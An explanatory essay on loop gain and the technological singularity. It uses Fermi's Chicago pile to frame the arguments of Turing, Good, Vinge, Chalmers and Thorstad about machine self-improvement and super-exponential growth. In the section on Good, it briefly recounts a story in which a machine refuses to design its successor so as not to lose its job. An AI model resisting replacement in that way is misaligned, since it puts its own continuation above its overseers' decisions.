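# Critical thresholds of positive feedback in technological change

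## What it means for feedback to pass a critical threshold

The technological singularity is a break in history that many futurists expect once technological progress feeds on itself strongly enough. The online encyclopedia Citizendium, in an article reproduced by EncycloSearch, defines it as the phenomenon and effects of "reaching a critical threshold of positive-feedback technological change". According to the article, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge are among those who expect such an event within a few decades, and forecasters expect humans and machines to merge into a new kind of being.

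The definition does not depend on the merger, which is a guess about consequences. It makes two claims, the second much harder to establish than the first. The first is that technological change involves positive feedback, a process whose output increases its own later input. For example, engineers design computer chips with computers, and better chips make the next design easier. Hardly anyone disputes this claim. The second is that the feedback has a strength, that its behaviour changes in kind at some particular strength, and that technology will reach that point. Readers often take the word "singularity" to imply also that growth past the threshold heads for infinity and that the change arrives suddenly. Neither claim is part of the definition, and either can be false while the rest is true.

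### Loop gain

"Positive" refers only to direction. When frightened savers empty a bank and so frighten other savers, that is positive feedback too.

The strength of a feedback loop is its loop gain, k, the number of further units of change that one unit causes in one turn of the loop. Suppose a team uses its own software tools to write better tools, and each unit of improvement lets the team find another half unit in the next round. The half unit leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and the whole series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2. The feedback doubles the original improvement and then dies out. For any k below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), so a gain of 0.9 turns one unit into 10 and a gain of 0.99 turns it into 100. At exactly 1, every turn adds as much as the one before, and the total grows linearly. At 1.1, successive turns add 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 and so on. The total passes 18 after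 ten turns and 1,200 after fifty, and it keeps growing without limit as long as k stays at 1.1.

That last condition matters because a process can use up whatever made k large, such as fuel or easy ideas. The formula also shows why knowing that feedback exists is little help in predicting its effect. If someone measures a gain of 0.95, with a possible error of 0.1 in either direction, the true effect could be anything from about a sevenfold amplification to a runaway.

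### The Chicago pile

Nuclear engineers use the same number. On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first man-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. Some of these split other atoms, while others escape or are absorbed by impurities. Here k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, after subtracting these losses.

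The team approached the threshold from below, layer by layer. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and a pile with k below 1 multiplies their number by a finite factor. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, listed the counts per minute at the centre: 42 at layer 15, 1,360 at layer 45, 12,400 at layer 54, and for layer 57 only the word "divergent". Some of the rise came from the pile's greater size, so he allowed for this by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. This ratio would have stayed constant if the lattice could only just have sustained a reaction at infinite size. It fell from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54, and extrapolated to zero at about layer 56. Fermi therefore knew roughly where the threshold lay before he crossed it, and during the last stages of building he kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons,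 inside the pile.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes how the physicist George Weil then drew out the last control rod in steps. After each earlier step the neutron count rose and levelled off, as it must when k is below 1, but after the final step it kept climbing. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 by Fermi's estimate, and the intensity doubled roughly once a minute. The first run ended at about half a watt, which the department's *CP-1 Goes Critical* compares to the power of a small light bulb.

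The growth was slow for two reasons. The excess was only 0.0006, and at that gain a quantity needs about 1,155 turns of the loop to double. The turns were also slow on average because, as Fermi explained, a small percentage of the neutrons come out late. These delayed neutrons come from the later breakdown of fission products, not from the fission itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) put their share at about 0.6 percent and calculated that without them k drops to 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946. The prompt neutrons, which are released at once, could therefore not keep the reaction going by themselves, and the growth had to wait for the delayed ones.

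If k had been about half a percent higher, just above 1.006, prompt neutrons alone would have sustained the chain reaction, without the wait for delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky estimates that with a prompt k of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi's report contains no comparable figure. Adding enough layers to the pile would have created this danger by raising k well past 1.006. Fermi calculated that the pile's materials had an average reproduction factor of about 1.054, and that the escape of neutrons through the surface held the effective value down to 1.0006.

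The speed of a self-sustaining process depends on both k and its generation time, the calendar time that one turn of the loop takes. Growth continues if k is above 1, but a doubling may take a fraction of a second, a minute or, for a technology, decades.

Yudkowsky's account mostly agrees with the histories, but two details are doubtful. He says the intensity doubled every two minutes, but Fermi's two minutes was the "relaxation time", in which the intensity grows by a factor of about 2.7, so it doubled in less time than that. He also says the reaction ran for twenty-eight minutes. The U.S. Department of Energy gives the same figure, the interval from 3:25 to 3:53 p.m., but a footnote in its 1982 pamphlet corrects the starting time to 3:36. UChicago News' *First nuclear reactor explained* treats the twenty-eight minutes as the time it took to reach a self-sustaining reaction. Physics Today's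 *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) puts the critical run at 4.5 minutes, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) puts it at less than five.

Fermi's numbers suggest a shorter run. By his conversion from counts to watts, half a watt was about 175 times the intensity at layer 54, or between seven and eight doublings. Twenty-eight minutes at Yudkowsky's rate would produce fourteen. The discrepancy doesn't affect Yudkowsky's point about k.

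Yudkowsky uses the atomic pile to sort opinions about artificial intelligence, and he says he is not arguing by analogy. Alan Turing had already compared minds with atomic piles in 1950. If k is below 1, an AI working to improve itself soon runs out of improvements it can make, which Yudkowsky calls a "fizzle". If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", steady growth like that of the world economy, though perhaps faster. An "explosion" needs the equivalent of a prompt k well above 1, which means that the AI can reinvest its gains at once, for instance by rewriting its own software, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

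### Strength, level and date

Writers on the singularity use "threshold" for three different things, and the pile helps to separate them.

The critical strength of feedback is k = 1. It is a pure number and applies to neutrons and inventions alike.

A critical level is the amount of something, such as 56 layers of brick, at which k reaches 1. It matters only for that reason, and it depends on conditions. Less pure graphite would have absorbed more neutrons, and the team would have needed a bigger pile. In forecasts about technology the level is usually an ability, most often human-level skill at designing machines, though it can also be a population size or a stock of knowledge. A critical level of ability is called a capability threshold. Anyone who predicts that human-level AI will set off an explosion is predicting both that machines will reach that level and that k will pass 1 when they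 do. Someone could consistently accept the first prediction and reject the second, because improvements may be so hard to find that k is only 0.7 even when machines are as able as their designers. It is also possible that k will pass 1 well before machines match people at everything.

A critical threshold is also different from a finite-time singularity, the date at which the growth curve of certain equations goes to infinity. The pile had no such date, because with k constant and above 1, the intensity is finite at every moment, however large it becomes. An equation that does have such a date need not contain a critical level. The same law can hold from the beginning, with growth accelerating throughout and no moment at which the process changes character, so the date a forecaster reads off such a curve is not the point at which feedback passes a critical threshold.

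### Kinds of growth

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount each period, exponential when it gains the same percentage each period, and super-exponential when the percentage gain keeps rising.

| Period | Linear: add 1 | Exponential: double | Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
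| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

The percentage gain falls from 100 to 20 in the linear column, stays at 100 in the exponential column, and rises from 100 to 500 in the last column. Every entry in the last column would be finite however far the table were extended, so super-exponential growth does not by itself imply that a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time.

A constant k above 1 gives exponential growth. Growth is faster than exponential only if the feedback strengthens, or its cycles shorten, as the technology advances. Economists and futurists often write this as dA/dt = cA^p, where A is the level of technology, c is a constant and p is the growth exponent. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg's survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes three cases. If p is 1, growth is exponential and A always stays finite. If p is above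 1, growth is super-exponential and, in this equation, A reaches infinity in finite time. If p is below 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls.

The growth exponent p therefore also has a critical value of 1, so it is easily confused with the loop gain k. A loop gain of 1 separates change that dies out from change that continues, while a growth exponent of 1 separates a steady percentage growth rate from a rising one. A process can pass the first threshold without passing the second, as the pile did when its k exceeded 1 but its percentage growth rate stayed constant.

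Steady exponential growth is poor evidence of an approaching threshold, because its percentage growth rate is constant. Yet forecasts of the singularity generally rest on the exponential growth of information technologies and other sciences, according to the Citizendium article. If feedback produces that growth, k has been above 1 all along and the threshold is in the past. The growth may instead have an outside cause, such as a steadily growing number of engineers, in which case we can infer little about k from it. Anyone who predicts a break needs some further reason to expect the rate to rise.

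### The word "singularity"

The use of "singularity" for a break in human history goes back to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

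Later writers have built more on the remark than it supports. Ulam does not date the conversation or quote von Neumann directly, so nobody can be sure which of them chose the word "singularity". He introduces the remark just after von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science, and it includes nothing about machines that design machines or a critical strength of feedback. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves wildly, while a curve that just rises to infinity has a different kind of singularity, called a pole. It is unclear whether either man meant the technical term. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the draft "in haste" and that there was still time for changes.

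Sandberg counts nine senses that the term has since acquired. Two depend directly on a feedback loop: self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools, and the intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems build even smarter ones. Accelerating change, Kurzweil's sense, requires only exponential or faster growth. The emergence of superintelligence means reaching a critical level and need not involve feedback. Sandberg shows this with a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly. The machines overtake people without any acceleration, but this may still look sudden to observers who notice little difference between machines far below the human range.

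Other senses have even less to do with the strength of a loop. A prediction horizon is a limit on what people today can foresee. A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation, such as machines succeeding humanity, and a complexity disaster is a crisis that comes from growing interconnection. The inflexion point is the moment on an S-shaped curve when growth begins to slow, which is nearly the reverse of a runaway. The ninth sense is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible.

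He considers three groupings major: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. A page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, attributes much the same division to Yudkowsky and assigns the three schools to Kurzweil, Vinge and the statistician I. J. Good. Individual authors do not fit neatly into these schools. Vinge (1993) began with a capability threshold, predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He then added feedback, since he saw no reason why such minds would not create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) still described the essential change as reaching a level of creativity and intellect beyond that of present-day humans, rather than a strength of feedback.

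Sandberg complains that the mathematical sound of the word "singularity" leads critics to assume that every version of the idea needs an infinite quantity, and so to dismiss the idea as unphysical. He answers that Newton's and Einstein's equations of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take as signs that the theory stops applying there. On his reading, a growth model that goes to infinity at some date may still describe the years before that date well, but near the date, something the model leaves out will determine what happens.

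## Machines able to design better machines

A forecast that technology will run away once machines match human designers needs an argument connecting that level of ability to the loop gain. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, describe a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Several writers supplied parts of the necessary argument between 1950 and 2010.

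### Turing's subcritical and supercritical minds

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, used the atomic pile as an analogy when discussing an old objection to thinking machines. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, a person can put an idea into a machine, and the machine will respond and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing (1950) observed that a neutron entering a small atomic pile also causes a disturbance that dies away, but that in a large enough pile the disturbance grows.

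In the analogy, ideas correspond to neutrons, so a mind's k is the average number of new ideas it produces in response to an idea. Suppose two people learn that a disease spreads through water. One concludes that boiling the water would be wise and has no further ideas. The other wonders about the wells, then about the drains near the wells, then about who digs the drains, and ends up with what Turing calls a whole "theory", made of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, that a "smallish proportion" are supercritical, and that animal minds are very definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

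Turing didn't answer, and he admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument. He described it and another analogy as "recitations tending to produce belief". The loop he described is also narrower than the one later writers need, because ideas multiply inside a mind without making it more able. Elsewhere in the article he expected that machines would soon help write their own programs and predict the effects of changes to their own structure, but he never connected this to his analogy with the atomic pile.

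The analogy also leaves out conversation. Suppose each member of a group responds to an idea with half a new idea on average, and each idea reaches three members, who think of different things. Each idea then leads to 1.5 new ones, so the group is supercritical even though each member alone is subcritical. It therefore matters a good deal whether one compares a machine with a person or with a profession.

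### Good's argument and its missing premise

The statistician I. J. Good put the ability of the machine itself into the loop. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. His argument takes up a single sentence after the definition. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

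1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step has a small gap, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers's paper *The Singularity* (2010) fills this gap. People designed the first such machine, so it is one of the machines people can design. A better designer can design a machine better than any of those, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor, and so on.

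The fourth step has a larger gap. The argument so far gives an endless sequence of machines, each better than the one before, but the sequence could improve very slowly. Good also needs to assume that the improvement from one machine to the next does not shrink too quickly, and that each machine does not take too long to produce its successor. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 prevents each successor from taking a century. Good stated neither assumption and wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky treats the whole passage as a question about growth rates, namely how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. That seems the right way to read it, and it means that Good raised the question but did not answer it.

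Good came closest to supplying the missing premise with a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but he thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would make the machine ultraintelligent. If so, a modest increase in spending near human level would produce an enormous gain in intelligence. Good offered no evidence for this guess, and it doesn't address how much a better designer can achieve with the same budget, which his argument depends on.

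Good considered one way the sequence might stop. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. In his best-known line, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end their quotations just before that condition.

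Good's threshold lies well above human level, since his machine must far surpass everyone at everything. Until such a machine existed, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership. He thought the success of these partnerships would attract large grants for further development, which is also a feedback loop, though one entirely below his threshold.

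### Vinge's several routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, set a lower threshold than Good did, requiring only an intelligence greater than human. He saw four ways to reach it. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady progress of hardware up to that time.

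He suspected that the third route was much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest problems of development are already solved in human beings. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks in any written intelligence test. On this route it is hard to identify a machine that crosses a threshold, because the ability belongs to the person and the computer together.

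Vinge used evolution to argue that progress would speed up. Natural selection tests variations on live animals, so a species often adapts no faster than its members breed and die. People can imagine what would happen instead, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations even faster would outpace people as people outpaced other animals. The comparison supports a single jump in speed each time a new kind of mind appears, but it provides no evidence that each new kind will produce the next one.

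Vinge separately expected predictability to break down at the singularity, where "our models must be discarded". He does not explain why at length, but his comparison of dogs and people suggests the reason. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weakly" superhuman, and a mind of a better kind "strongly" superhuman. Even after a thousand years of a dog's experience, a sped-up dog's mind might never arrive at a human insight. People trying to predict a strongly superhuman mind would be in the dog's position, and their forecasts of human affairs would be worth little once such minds directed those affairs. According to Vinge, science fiction writers had already run into this problem, because they could no longer plausibly imagine the future beyond a certain point.

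This argument requires only that machines reach a certain level of intelligence, and does not depend on k. A single strongly superhuman machine would be enough to make the forecasts unreliable, even if it never built a successor. Runaway feedback, however, can be quite predictable, as Fermi showed when he calculated in advance where his pile would go critical.

Vinge also described what people would see if the singularity never came. Hardware improvement would level off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complicated design work it requires. The world would have very powerful computers that never became aware. This period would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In terms of loop gain, each generation of computers would help too little with the design of the next.

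### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers wanted opponents of his argument to see exactly what they could deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", which prevent intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop would be a defeater. If better designs are too hard to find, however, the systems lack that capacity, and the third premise is false.

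That third premise plays the same role in the argument as Good's fourth step. Chalmers supports it with what he calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let I be the intelligence of a designer and D that of the best machine it can design. Under the thesis, D = aI, where a is a constant. If people have an intelligence of 100 and can design a machine of 110, then a is 1.1. That machine can design one of 121, which can design one of 133.1. The successive gains are 10, 11 and 12.1 points, each 1.1 times the last, so the loop gain k is 1.1. If the thesis holds and the first machine is more intelligent than its makers, k is above 1.

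In a weaker version of the thesis, each extra point in the designer (I) adds only half a point to what it can design (D), while the first machine still reaches 110. Then D = 60 + I/2, and each gain is half the previous one.

| Generation | Each gain 1.1 times the last | Each gain equal to the last | Each gain half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 115 |
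| 3 | 133.1 | 130 | 117.5 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 150 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 200 | 119.98 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 600 | just under 120 |

Every machine in the last column designs a better machine, without end. But the gains add up to 10/(1 − 1/2), or 20 points, so no machine in the sequence exceeds 120. Chalmers's informal version of Good's reasoning, in which each machine can design one more intelligent than itself, is true of every machine in this column.

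Shrinking gains can still produce an explosion. If the first gain were 10 points and each later gain were 99 percent of the one before, the ceiling would lie 1,000 points above human level, which might be enough for an explosion. Shrinking gains also do not always imply a ceiling. With gains of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and so on (10 divided by the number of the generation), the total grows without limit, although the machines would need 12,367 generations to get from 100 to 200. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics will end the sequence somewhere, but his argument requires the gains to stay large enough to carry machines far beyond people first.

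Faster machines shorten the time between generations but do not change the loop gain. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. In his example, the first round takes two years, each later round takes half as long as the one before, and each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its predecessor. Within four years, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. If the machines in the last column of the table followed the same timetable, there would also be infinitely many generations in four years, but intelligence would rise only to 120. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers made rapidity part of the definition of a singularity, so a large but slow rise in intelligence would no longer count as one.

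His evidence for proportionality is slight. He suggests that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent. His example is Turing, whose design ability, he says, was a relatively small amount above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and is not evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and far worse at designing computers. Thorstad adds that Turing's success could equally show that his design ability was enormous. Both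 criticisms seem correct, and they leave the proportionality thesis as an assumption.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he raises five objections to the claim about the growth that would follow. He takes the claim to be that machine intelligence would rise at an accelerating rate until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

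Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He thinks growth like this is so unusual that it has a low prior probability, and that a few suggestive considerations cannot make it credible. He adds that even exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. The best reply is that the burden depends on how much one claims. Twenty years is consistent with Chalmers's "within decades". *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, while the objections to it have much less force. This reply works only for those who retreat to the weaker claim, and anyone who expects superintelligence within days must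 still provide the evidence Thorstad asks for.

The second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and a cleverer angler faces the same depleted pond, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove the difficulty. He cites falling research productivity in drugs, farming and computer chips.

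Defenders of the hypothesis can accept that improvements get harder to find, because self-improving machines also do more research as they improve. Suppose each doubling of machine ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the previous one, and machines of twice the ability do twice as much research in a year. Each doubling then takes 1.5/2, or three quarters, as long as the last, and progress speeds up. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on how fast the difficulty grows compared with research effort. Thorstad himself points out that several defenders of the hypothesis build diminishing productivity into their models.

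The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers another way to fill Good's gap in *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposes that a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it, which he calls optimization power, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential (a growth exponent p of 1). For his more explosive case, Bostrom lets recalcitrance fall in inverse proportion to intelligence, which makes p equal to 2. In support, he asks readers to suppose that roughly constant effort has doubled a system's capacity every eighteen months, about as fast as hardware and software have improved in the past. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, since chip research had to increase about eighteenfold to sustain the doublings, and that a chip's capacity is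 not the same as intelligence. He is clearly right about the history. The record of chips does not support falling recalcitrance and, if anything, suggests that it rose.

The third objection is that bottlenecks limit how much the process can speed up. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects at least some parts of AI development to be hard to speed up, such as mining, building factories and generating power, and he suspects that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole loop, but with a tenfold gain, ten years of work would still take only one, and a slow step can set a minimum generation time without pushing k below 1. If every new generation of machines has to wait two years for a factory, and each is still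 a larger improvement than the last, the process is above the threshold, though slower than its enthusiasts hoped. Thorstad's objection is strongest against an explosion that takes days.

The fourth objection is that growth in nature runs into physical limits. Chips overheat when engineers pack in more transistors, new chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers would agree that limits exist, but he replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them, so machines could reach a limit and still far surpass people. This reply addresses limits set by the laws of physics but is weaker against shortages of energy and money, which can limit growth much sooner.

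Last, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He relies on a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows linearly when computing power grows exponentially, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

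This objection depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one, wherever on the scale the two players are. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds against a fixed opponent, so the same progress looks linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Chalmers's argument has the same problem. If intelligence is measured by its logarithm, gains of 10 percent per generation become equal steps, and the loop gain drops from 1.1 to exactly 1 without any change in the machines. The ceiling in the halving case remains when the scale changes, because no machine in the sequence passes the one first labelled 120, however the points are renumbered. To settle the matter, both sides would need to know how much useful design work a machine does and how that amount changes as the machine improves,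 which they can't learn from a general measure of intelligence.

### Is human level a special point?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) objected that Chalmers's reasoning, if it were sound, would show that the singularity already exists. This might follow because people have long made things that improve the next generation of designers, such as writing, mathematics and computers. If gains in design ability always bring proportionate gains, the sequence began long ago, and the thesis gives no special role to the point at which a machine matches a person. Chalmers could answer that the human brain stayed the same in all those earlier rounds, and that a machine would remove this constraint. Whether human level is special then depends on how much changes when a machine passes it.

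Suppose 1,000 equally able engineers develop AI systems, each contributing one unit of work. Adding a machine slightly below human level, worth 0.95 units, brings the total to 1,000.95, while adding one slightly above human level, worth 1.05 units, brings it to 1,001.05. The difference is about one part in ten thousand, too small for anyone measuring the project's progress to tell which machine had joined.

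The example shows a weakness in the step that Chalmers added to Good's argument. A large community designed the machine over many years, but Good's definition and Chalmers's AI+ both compare the machine's intelligence with that of individuals. A machine can outperform any individual engineer and still be unable, alone, to repeat the profession's work in building it, let alone improve on that work.

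The obvious answer is to run many copies. With 100,000 copies, the total is 96,000 units if each works at 0.95 of human level and 106,000 if each works at 1.05. Both totals are roughly 100 times the original 1,000, and they differ from each other by about 10 percent. The large increase comes from the number of copies, which depends on their cost, and it occurs whether the machines are slightly below or slightly above human level. Bowden's joke had a serious point, because a machine half as good as an engineer, at a hundredth of an engineer's salary, does several hundred times as much work for the money as a machine at 1.05 that costs ten salaries.

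This arithmetic assumes that each copy contributes as much as an additional human researcher. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a critic doubted this because each new researcher brings different ideas and training, while every copy is the same. Davidson's co-author replied with the example of a talented engineer named Ava and a machine that duplicates her. Her copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring would soon be taking on people less able than Ava. The critic accepted that a few copies would contribute nearly as much as the arithmetic assumes, but thought that a company made up entirely of Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with her blind spots in every department. Neither had data. The disagreement affects how large the effect is more than whether it exists, since even if each copy contributed only a tenth of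 the assumed amount, 100,000 machines would be equivalent to about ten times the original staff.

The difference between a machine slightly below human level and one slightly above it might matter a great deal, depending on what the figure of 0.95 means. The example assumed that the machine does everything slightly worse than an engineer. It could instead do 95 percent of the work as well as anyone and be unable to do the remaining 5 percent. People would then have to do that part, and the project could go at most twenty times faster than before, however many copies of the machine ran. That limit would disappear once machines could do the last 5 percent.

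Much of the acceleration could arrive while people are still indispensable. The maximum speed-up is twofold when machines can do half the work, tenfold at 90 percent and a hundredfold at 99 percent. Whether machines can do all of the work depends on their worst necessary skill, not their average, so a system could be far above human level in most respects for years and still need people.

The standard of comparison also rises, because the engineers whom a new machine has to surpass will already be using the previous one. Good expected people and machines to work as partners, and Vinge proposed that chess tournaments admit human-computer teams, to find out whether a player with a program could do better than either alone. A system slightly better than an unaided engineer may be worse than an engineer with last year's system, in which case it becomes another tool for the team. To find out how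 close such a team is to the threshold, one would have to measure how much the current system speeds up and improves the team's work on the next.

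## Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date

Suppose a team did measure how much its current system speeds up work on the next. It would still need an equation to turn the measurement into a forecast, and the usual choice is the power law dA/dt = cA^p. This equation has an exact solution. If A0 is the level of technology at the start, then for any p other than 1

A^(1−p) = A0^(1−p) + (1 − p)ct.

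When p is 1/2, for example, technology eventually grows as the square of time. When p is 1, the formula reduces to 1 = 1, and the solution is instead the exponential A = A0e^(ct).

When p is above 1, the left side equals 1/A^(p−1), and the right side falls by the same amount each year until it reaches zero, at the date

t* = 1/(c(p − 1)A0^(p−1)).

The fraction 1/A^(p−1) can shrink to zero only if A grows to infinity, so A is infinite at t*.

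In the following table, c is 0.05 and A0 is 1, so technology starts out growing at 5 percent a year in every column.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 1.1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 2.18 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 2.87 | infinite |
| 100 | 12.3 | 148 | 1,024 | |
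| 200 | 36 | 22,026 | infinite | |

### Reading a date off the curve

With p = 2, the curve reaches infinity in year 20. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (ten years, then five, then two and a half), so infinitely many fit into the twenty years. At year 5 the curve is only about 4 percent above the exponential, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. At year 10, A is 2.0, against 1.65 for the exponential, and by year 19 it is 20, against 2.6.

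The curve follows the same equation in year 1 and in year 19, so the place where it seems to turn upwards is not a threshold. That place depends on the height of the chart. If the vertical axis ends at 10, the bend seems to come around year 15, and if it ends at 1,000, the line looks flat until the last six months.

The date is also very sensitive to p. The time remaining is 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate. At 5 percent a year, an exponent of 2 leaves 20 years, 1.1 leaves 200 and 1.05 leaves 400. At the same growth rate, a forecaster who estimated p at 1.1, plus or minus 0.1, would have to give a range from 100 years to never. The same caution applies to the dates that several authors have obtained by fitting such curves to world population.

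In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked out how the date changes as p approaches 1. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that, in suitable units of time, the curve reaches infinity at time n. An exponent of 1.1 means n = 10, which is year 200 in the table, where one unit is 20 years. The date gets later as n grows, but it is finite for every exponent above 1.

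### Faster than exponential, but always finite

Every super-exponential curve in the table reaches infinity at a definite date because it follows a power law, but some other super-exponential curves never do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives a more general condition. Let dA/dt = f(A), where f can be almost any function. Technology takes a time of about dA/f(A) to rise from A to A + dA, so the total time to rise from A0 to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If the integral is finite, technology reaches infinity after that time, and otherwise it never does. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = 0.05A², the integral from 1 to infinity is 20, which matches the table.

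The function f(A) = A log A, with natural logarithms, fails the condition. The proportional growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also goes to infinity, though extremely slowly. A therefore grows as a double exponential, meaning that log A grows exponentially.

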